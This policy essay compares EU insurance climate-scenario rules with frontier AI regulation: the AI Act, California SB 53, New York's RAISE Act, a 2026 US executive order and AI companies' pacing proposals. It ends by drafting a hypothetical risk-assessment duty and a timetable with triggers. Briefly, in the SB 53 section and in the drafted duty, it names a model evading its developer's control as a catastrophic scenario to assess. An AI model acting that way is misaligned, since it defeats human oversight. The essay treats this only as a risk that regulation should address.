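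The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with Article 55. The code states that even adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

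For the first year that developers had duties under the AI Act, the Commission could not investigate or fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models itself, order safeguards, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

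According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the rules become enforceable only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. Developers replace their models quickly, so this later date probably applies to few models that are still at the frontier.

The European Commission intends to start with dialogue rather than fines. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers where those are not enough. It held such dialogues throughout the first year. Insurance supervisors usually take a similar approach to a weak ORSA.

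It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough staff for this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

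### California's SB 53

California turned the frameworks that companies already published into a legal requirement. In the law's text, the legislature finds that major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently and sufficiently (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. Within 30 days of making a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification. By the time they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the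 results.

The law is more precise than Article 45a about which risks count. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Developers still decide which capabilities would create such a risk and how to test for them.

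California's rules also cover models that a company uses only internally, since a developer may rely on a powerful model for research long before releasing it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A developer can incur that penalty by breaking its own framework, for example by releasing a model above a threshold it promised never to exceed. But $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and a developer can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less in its framework.

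Legislators weakened SB 53 considerably before passing it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the bill as a step back from direct mandates after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures. An earlier Assembly analysis mentions an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties, but not to undergo an audit. It is stricter on one point, because it sets a lower threshold for a catastrophe than the earlier version, which required harm to more than 100 people.

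The revenue limit creates a problem similar to the one created by the exemption for small and non-complex insurers. A developer with $300 million in revenue and a dangerous model would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, but would not have to publish a framework or a risk assessment. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so this developer would not face the $1 million penalty even if it failed to report an incident. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need another law. Under the EU's AI Act, the same developer would normally have to assess its model fully.

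### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law copies most of California's, including the thresholds, the definition of catastrophic risk and the quarterly summaries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is tougher than California's law in a few places. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years, and pay the costs of supervision.

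The supervisor is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the department will now oversee large AI developers that have nothing to do with finance. The office can write further rules, including additional reporting requirements, but it is still very small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September.

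Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened registration under its RAISE Act on 10 November, and that a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027. A week after registration opened, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

The EU's reporting duties still differ from those in California and New York. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, but nobody is hurt. Under the EU code, the developer should tell the AI Office within five days. Under the two states' laws, theft of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the developer would probably not have to tell either state.

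The state laws could also face a federal challenge. In December 2025, President Trump issued an order intended to preempt or penalise burdensome state AI rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) thought states were certain to contest any concrete steps to carry it out. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and New York kept preparing to enforce its act. But under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

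### The US order of June 2026

In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 (Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026)). It deals with one kind of risk, the ability of AI models to carry out cyberattacks, which officials measure with classified tests. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The government can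 share its findings with developers but has no duty to publish them.

The order sets no penalty for refusing. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order as stating that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The White House also denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying that oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", as quoted by the law firm King & Spalding.

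A June 2026 article in Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony after phone calls from tech leaders, and that one concern was that voluntary review could become a licence requirement. The version Trump signed twelve days later cut the access period from 90 days to 30.

Two events that month made the concern more credible. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted organisations (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

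The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that same day that the order had created an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) agreed, and added that the administration had reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" in early August but declined to publish it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reached a similar view in October. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

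As the critics say, the government stopped or limited two releases. But it did so before the framework was reportedly complete, and in Anthropic's case it used export controls, which exist independently of the order. So although the June events show what the government can do to a developer, they don't show how the framework works.

Calling this "licensing" may also overstate how predictable it is. A company applying for a licence can normally read the criteria, expect a decision and challenge a refusal. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes "case-by-case interventions without clear rules", which are harder to plan for. Insurance Europe complained that EIOPA's guidance would become a de facto standard, but insurers could at least read it. A developer that releases a model without offering early access breaks no rule in the order, but after June it can't be sure that another agency won't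 intervene.

### The duties compared

| Instrument | Who is covered | What they must assess | How often | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | Severe risks, against the company's own thresholds | Throughout a model's life | Anyone, as far as the company publishes it | None |
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Systemic risks | Before release, then normally every six months for top models | AI Office in full; summaries for the public where necessary | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
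| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks | For each new or substantially modified model; summaries on internal use every three months | Public summaries; confidential summaries on internal use go to the state | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Same, if the model has a link to New York | Same | Same | Same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| June 2026 order | Developers of models the NSA director designates | Cyber capabilities, tested by the government | Before release | Federal government | None in the order |
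| Article 45a, for insurers | Insurers with material climate exposure, except small and non-complex ones | At least two climate scenarios | At least every three years | National supervisor | Set by national law |

### The order of steps

California's sequence is the closest to the insurance one. In both cases, legislators turned part of earlier non-binding texts into law, partly because they thought existing practice or rules left too much uncertain or inconsistent. California moved faster. Its duty took effect 27 months after Anthropic published the first framework, whereas Article 45a starts to apply 69 months after EIOPA's opinion.

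The texts also had different authors. EIOPA, a public authority, wrote the opinion, and EU legislators adopted a minimum from it for every covered insurer. In California, the companies wrote the frameworks, and the law requires each large developer to follow its own. The state lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum safety standard for any of them.

With the AI Act, the EU did the reverse and passed the law before anyone had written the detailed method. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, two days after EIOPA published its opinion, but included no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and Council added those during the negotiations, as they later did with sustainability risk plans for insurers. The duties for these models took 51 months from proposal to application, and the Commission could not enforce them until month 63. Article 45a will have taken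 64 months, so starting with the law did not make the EU much faster.

The code had a precedent in the capability thresholds that companies had been using since 2023. Its risk tiers closely resemble those thresholds, so developers had already tried part of the method voluntarily.

The best insurance comparison for the AI Act is Article 44 of Solvency II, which also imposes a duty and leaves the details to a later text. AI developers received a code shortly before their duty applied, while insurers must write their first sustainability risk plans without the postponed standards. The code was ready in time partly because it was voluntary, and so only needed the Commission and the member states' AI Board to confirm that it was adequate.

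The AI Act also gave developers a year in which the duty applied but fines did not, which made the code's lateness less of a problem. Insurers have had two years to prepare for their duties, but supervisors can enforce them from the first day.

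## How frontier AI duties could be phased in

The EU gave insurers guidance on climate scenarios before it legislated on them, but it passed its AI law before the code of practice for developers was published. Legislators who want to extend duties on frontier AI could follow either order. They could also leave risk assessment voluntary, or require outsiders to test and approve models. The insurance precedent can help them choose, but it is one case from an industry that changes much more slowly, so any lesson for AI is an inference.

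### Guidance first, then law

Good rules are hard to write for a practice that barely exists. Under guidance, companies can try different methods, supervisors can see which ones are useful, and legislators can later make those compulsory. Guidance is also easier to correct than legislation. The UK's PRA replaced its climate guidance in about seven months, whereas a change to Article 45a would have to go through the EU's legislature and then national ones.

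In an older example from banking, the New York clearing house supervised its member banks when the country had no central bank. It inspected a bank when rumours spread about it, published the findings, and could suspend or expel a bank that did badly. This supervision rested on agreement until statute later took it over. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over frontier AI, cites this history to support its own proposal, which would rest on a contract rather than a law.

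But the clearing house could seriously hurt a bank by expelling it, whereas the Seoul commitments on frontier AI have no equivalent penalty. The banking history is therefore stronger evidence for enforced agreements than for promises alone.

### Law first, details later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) recommends that governments immediately require developers to follow high-level principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. Regulators would closely monitor how developers comply, and would add specific rules as good practice emerges.

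Some of their assumptions seem to be reasons to wait. They think the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are still new, and developers are best placed to improve them. But they also think that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, and that a regulator can judge whether a company's practice is adequate long before it could write a detailed rule itself. For example, a developer could submit a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough), and the regulator would look for weaknesses in it.

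Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that regulators can also start with specific rules and move towards principles. In US nuclear regulation, in-house experts first wrote concrete rules, which regulators later modified in light of a more principle-based approach. Starting with mostly specific rules might suit AI if adequate safety measures already existed, if outsiders such as academics could develop new ones just as well as the companies can, and if legal certainty were a key aim. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues did not think these conditions were met, but they still wanted specific rules straight away where possible, such as on what information developers must report.

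A broad principle is difficult to start with because it needs a capable regulator from the first day. "From Principles to Rules" assumes that regulators have limited expertise, and therefore recommends that governments build it up urgently. Article 45a is also short and leaves its main terms undefined, but insurance supervisors had years of experience reading ORSAs before they had to interpret "material".

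### Voluntary assessment

Competition may spread good practice faster than legislators can. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A company can also change a voluntary test immediately if a new model makes it useless, and it can try something better without a government's permission.

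Amodei does not think this is enough, since the same essay calls for legislation. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that commercial incentives can also drive a race to the bottom. He conceded there that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) reads this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete.

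Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's standard is "woefully inadequate", so the industry would be unsafe even if every company matched it. Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

Most leading AI developers had promised to assess severe risks before any law required it, whereas few insurers used climate scenarios before EIOPA's opinion. But insurers changed their practice when supervisors started asking about it, which would not happen in a purely voluntary system.

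### Outside testing or permission

A company that expects to earn billions from a model is badly placed to decide alone whether the model is safe enough. It may choose easy tests, or unintentionally interpret an ambiguous result in its own favour. Supporters of outside testing want someone else to check the evidence, and some also want the outside tester to be able to stop the company.

*Who Can Say No?* argues that bank supervision has worked this way for a century without crushing the banks. It also mentions regulatory markets, in which companies buy oversight from government-licensed private supervisors. Such markets could provide expertise sooner than a new agency, though a developer might choose the most lenient supervisor.

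Amodei's September essay compared independent monitoring of Anthropic to the supervision of banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He does not believe the AI industry can restrain its own excesses.

Even a strong power does not help if nobody uses it. *Who Can Say No?* gives the example of Credit Suisse, whose Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had broad powers, used many of them, and had worried about the bank for years. FINMA never used its strongest measure, and the bank collapsed over a weekend. It said afterwards that it also needed stronger powers. An AI supervisor would be at least as tempted to wait for clearer evidence, because blocking a popular model has immediate downsides and nobody sees the catastrophe it prevents.

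### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for slowing AI development when safety work falls behind. Anthropic's Amodei, whose proposal is more detailed, wants legislation to cover risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier.

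Companies would assess a model's risks each time they start to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also test it. Evaluators embedded in a company would have roughly the access of an employee and would check whether its safeguards work as the company describes. If the risk to the public were unacceptable, the government could block training, internal use or release through what Amodei calls a "well-defined administrative process".

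Amodei would also make companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before they use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and is trying a 14-day waiting period. It hopes to formalise these voluntary steps over time, so Amodei's plan combines outside control with a period of voluntary practice.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the response of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group supports the assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators. It also agrees that governments should be able to block a model, but expects disputed judgement calls under any procedure because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Its main objection is that the plan is too weak. It thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require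 an agreement with China, and it would rather pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

The group has also modelled how long the proposed delays would last, as have Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
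| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The two estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. They explain that a company would continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly weaker. A delay of 126 days is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei, in his September essay, hoped slowing down might provide. It is also shorter than the seven months the PRA took to consult on and finalise new guidance. The waiting period therefore looks more useful for testing a particular model than for writing rules.

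In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman set out two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman are asking AI companies to agree on the limits.

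Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses this as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh, since a company that had to prove its safeguards before each step would face a real constraint. But if companies judge the proof themselves, they can move an evolving limit whenever it becomes inconvenient.

Neither proposal will become law quickly. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Federal legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). That could change after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though they might still face opposition from the White House.

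In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks governments will try to slow AI at some point, and warns that policymakers will turn to flawed mechanisms if good ones aren't worked out now. This is a good reason to draft duties in detail even while they have little chance of passing.

### Is there time for another six-year sequence?

Insurers had 69 months between EIOPA's opinion and the start of the legal duty. If a government published its first AI guidance in December 2026 and moved at the same pace, its law would apply from September 2032. If the 69 months were counted from Anthropic's first safety framework in September 2023, the law would apply from June 2029.

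The AI Futures Project expects the most important changes well before either date. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term roughly means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best researchers without any AI. The update also puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

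Their biggest piece of evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's models had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up from AI on this scale by November 2026. Forecasts that change this much in one autumn could change back, but they are hardly a reason to choose a slow timetable.

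In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. They see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

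If Kapoor and colleagues are right, governments have more time to adapt labour law, schools and courts, but not necessarily more time to regulate the most dangerous uses of a model. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal group with a capable model could attack the hospital's computers next week. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient to such harms, which would reduce the damage, but there would still be reason to assess a model before release.

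A six-year sequence therefore looks too slow on either view, though far more so on the first. Legislators and member states took up most of that time, and EIOPA wrote its worked examples while they negotiated, so insurers did not need six years to learn from guidance. A government could keep the same order but finish sooner by publishing guidance on the day it proposes a law. California took 27 months from the first company framework to a binding duty. At that speed, a process that began in December 2026 would end in March 2029, which is still too late if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right.

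### A supervisor and a document to build on

When EIOPA issued its opinion, every covered insurer already had a supervisor, a board responsible for its ORSA, and a deadline for the next one, so EIOPA only had to add climate scenarios. This probably explains much of why a non-binding text worked, since German insurers started preparing when BaFin raised the subject, years before Article 45a would apply.

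Frontier AI has part of this foundation. Companies' safety frameworks and the model reports under the EU code could serve as the ORSA. The EU has a supervisor in the AI Office, and New York has a very small one. The US federal government has no law that gives a supervisor general authority over frontier models.

In the EU, guidance could work much as EIOPA's opinion did, because a supervisor can ask difficult questions about it. In a country without a supervisor, the insurance precedent provides little support for starting with guidance. Such a country would do better to pass a short law creating a supervisor, which could then develop the method. Schuett and colleagues recommend something similar, although they base their argument on the nature of AI rather than the experience of insurers.

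### No equivalent of two degrees

An insurer can choose from public climate scenarios, which all share global temperature as a common scale. Temperature is useful because no insurer controls it and scientists can relate it to floods, storms and crop failures, but AI has no such variable.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a shared measure for limits on AI development, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better predictions. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

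Perplexity could help a supervisor decide when a model is different enough to need a new assessment. It would be a poor counterpart to temperature in a climate scenario, because it measures a model's ability and not the resulting harm. Of two models with the same perplexity, one might refuse to help with a biological weapon while the other gives full instructions.

A supervisor could instead write scenarios around specific events, such as thieves stealing a model or a criminal using one to attack a power grid. Every developer would analyse the same events, so the supervisor could compare their answers and look for shared weaknesses. If five companies rely on the same type of filter, an attacker who defeats one company's filter may defeat all five, and no company's own assessment would reveal this.

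*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) addresses a related problem, the build-up of correlated risks inside AI companies, by borrowing from the buffers and stress tests that financial regulators introduced after 2008. It proposes two layers. In the first, a coordinator passes reports from people who find a problem to people who can defend against it. The second calibrates buffers. The paper calls the two fields structurally similar but says that borrowing requires "explicit translation", and the same caution applies to borrowing from Article 45a.

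### The harm falls mostly on outsiders

An ORSA examines what could happen to the insurer. This works reasonably well because a loss hits the insurer's own funds before it reaches customers, so protecting the company also protects them. Frontier AI is different because a developer could remain profitable after its model helps somebody cause an epidemic, at least until it is sued.

Suppose a developer can pay at most $10 billion in damages before it goes bankrupt, and its model has a one-in-200 chance each year of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $50 million, even if courts always hold it liable. A board that considers only the company's finances would refuse to spend $100 million a year to remove a risk that costs society ten times as much.

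Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation, so that a company could not defend itself just by showing that it had followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability "cannot do the job on its own". An AI rule modelled on the insurance one would also fall short if it covered only risks to "the business of the undertaking", because most of the danger is to people outside the company.

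Article 45a leaves insurers to judge whether climate risk is material, and several with comparable exposures reached different conclusions. AI developers have a greater incentive to find a risk immaterial, because others would bear most of the loss. This is the strongest reason for outside testing that the comparison with insurance provides.

### Who should be exempt

The EU exempts small and non-complex insurers from climate scenario analysis regardless of their climate exposure, and SB 53's revenue threshold similarly applies regardless of how dangerous a developer's model is.

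For AI, capability is a better test than company size. A small company with a dangerous model should assess it, but a huge company that only makes a model for sorting photographs should not have to. Schuett and colleagues similarly want strict oversight only for companies that develop frontier systems. But they assume that these companies are large enough to cope with legal uncertainty, and a small one might not be.

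The supervisor should still take a company's size into account. It could lend some of its testers to a small developer or accept a shorter report. Training compute can serve as a first filter, as it does in the EU, but developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of compute. The supervisor therefore also needs the power to apply the rules to a model below the compute threshold.

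### When the detailed standards are late

Insurers have to write their first sustainability risk plans without the postponed technical standards, but AI developers received the EU code just before their duties began.

Delay is the main danger of passing the law first. Legislators can limit it by writing a crude but usable method into the law, to apply until the regulator produces a better one. Developers would then know the minimum required of them, and the regulator could not weaken the duty by doing nothing. The method should be short, since Schuett and colleagues warn against too much detail at every level of law.

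### Article 45a rewritten for frontier AI

Some of Article 45a carries over to AI well, but its central clause does not:

| What Article 45a says | Does it carry over? |
| --- | --- |
| Assess whether the exposure is material | Yes, but the law should set the threshold and count harm to outsiders |
| Specify one scenario below 2°C and one significantly higher | No, because AI has no common scale; the idea of a mild and a severe case survives |
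| Analyse the impact on the business | No, because most of the harm falls on other people |
| Repeat the analysis at least every three years | No, because a developer may release several generations of models in that time |
| Review the scenarios in light of how earlier tools performed | Yes, and it should work better than for climate, because evidence arrives within months |
| Exempt small and non-complex firms | No, because a small developer can have a dangerous model |

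A hypothetical duty that keeps the useful parts might read as follows:

1. A developer must assess whether each of its frontier models could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must give its evidence to the supervisor.
2. If the model could do so, the developer must analyse the supervisor's scenarios for misuse, theft of the model, and loss of control over it. It must estimate the harm to outsiders in each scenario twice, first with its safeguards working and then with the most important one failing.
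3. The developer must finish this analysis before it uses the model internally or releases it. It must repeat the analysis every six months, and after any significant increase in capability.
4. At least once a year, the developer must compare its earlier results with incidents and outside tests, and correct its methods.
5. The supervisor may simplify the paperwork for a small developer, but may not exempt a model that could cause harm on the scale in paragraph 1.
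6. If the supervisor has not published its scenarios, the developer must write its own for the same three dangers.

The numbers in paragraph 1 come from SB 53, and the six-month interval from the EU code. The rest adapts Article 45a, with changes where the insurance rules have caused trouble. A provision like paragraph 6, for example, would have spared insurers some of their uncertainty about sustainability risk plans.

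Suppose a developer with $300 million in revenue, too little for SB 53's main duties to apply, had to do this. It might find that its model refuses almost all requests for help with a biological weapon, but gives expert-level help once somebody disables a filter. The second estimate under paragraph 2 would show that the model's safety depends on this filter. The developer's supervisor could then ask how easily an outsider could disable it.

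However, these six paragraphs would not stop the release. Like Article 45a, they require a company to investigate and report, and leave the decision to its board. The EU code already goes further by barring signatories from proceeding with a model whose risks they find unacceptable, but signatories write their own criteria for what is unacceptable. A later phase could give someone outside the company the power to refuse a release.

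### A timetable with triggers

Lifland and Kapoor cannot both be right about the next two years, and legislators cannot wait to find out which of them is. A timetable can allow for this by letting events, and not only dates, trigger the most demanding steps. The following version is a sketch, and the intervals are rough guesses informed by the AI Act and the insurance rules:

| Latest start | What begins | What would bring it forward |
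| --- | --- | --- |
| Month 0, when the law takes effect | Developers give the supervisor their existing frameworks and latest risk assessments | – |
| Month 3 | The supervisor publishes its first scenarios as non-binding guidance | – |
| Month 6 | The six-paragraph duty applies, without fines | A developer is about to use or release a model far more capable than its last one |
| Month 12 | Fines become possible, and licensed outsiders check every assessment | AI speeds up a developer's research by more than half, or an outside test contradicts a developer's own result |
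| No fixed date | A developer needs permission to use or release its most capable models, and must wait before using them to build others | Outsiders find that a model can carry out open-ended AI research on its own, or that a catastrophe is likely if one safeguard fails |
| Month 36 | The legislature reviews the whole scheme | – |

Guidance and law are introduced at almost the same time because the insurance precedent suggests that guidance works best when a supervisor backs it and a legal duty is expected to follow. The six months without fines are a shorter version of the AI Act's first year. The requirement to get permission comes last because it can do the most damage if the supervisor is incompetent, and because the supervisor needs some practice at reading assessments before it starts refusing models.

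A test result should automatically trigger the requirement for permission. FINMA had to choose to use its strongest power against Credit Suisse, and it never used it. With an automatic trigger, the supervisor has to approve the model before it can go ahead, and can't avoid the decision by waiting.

Measuring the triggers would be difficult. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Anthropic would then have passed the mark for outside checks before the law existed, although METR's range is wide enough that the true figure could be below 1.5. The rejected papers in Kapoor and colleagues' test suggest that the trigger for requiring permission was still some way off. Both results may be correct, since AI can write most of a laboratory's code without being able to choose a good research question. Outsiders would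 need to make these measurements regularly, because a developer that measured its own progress could delay its own regulation.

Suppose a government moved exceptionally fast and its law took effect on 1 July 2027. Under the normal timetable, the duty would apply from January 2028 and the outside checks from July 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right, a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist before January 2028. The triggers would then fire almost at once, and the supervisor would have to decide on permission with hardly any staff or experience. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, permission might not become necessary for years. Developers would meanwhile carry out assessments, most of which the EU already requires.

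The EU is therefore best placed to start early. The AI Office already receives model reports and can have a model restricted or withdrawn, so it could probably publish common scenarios as guidance without a new law. In the United States, progress over the next year or so may depend on state laws, voluntary steps such as Anthropic's, and what the federal government does with export controls.
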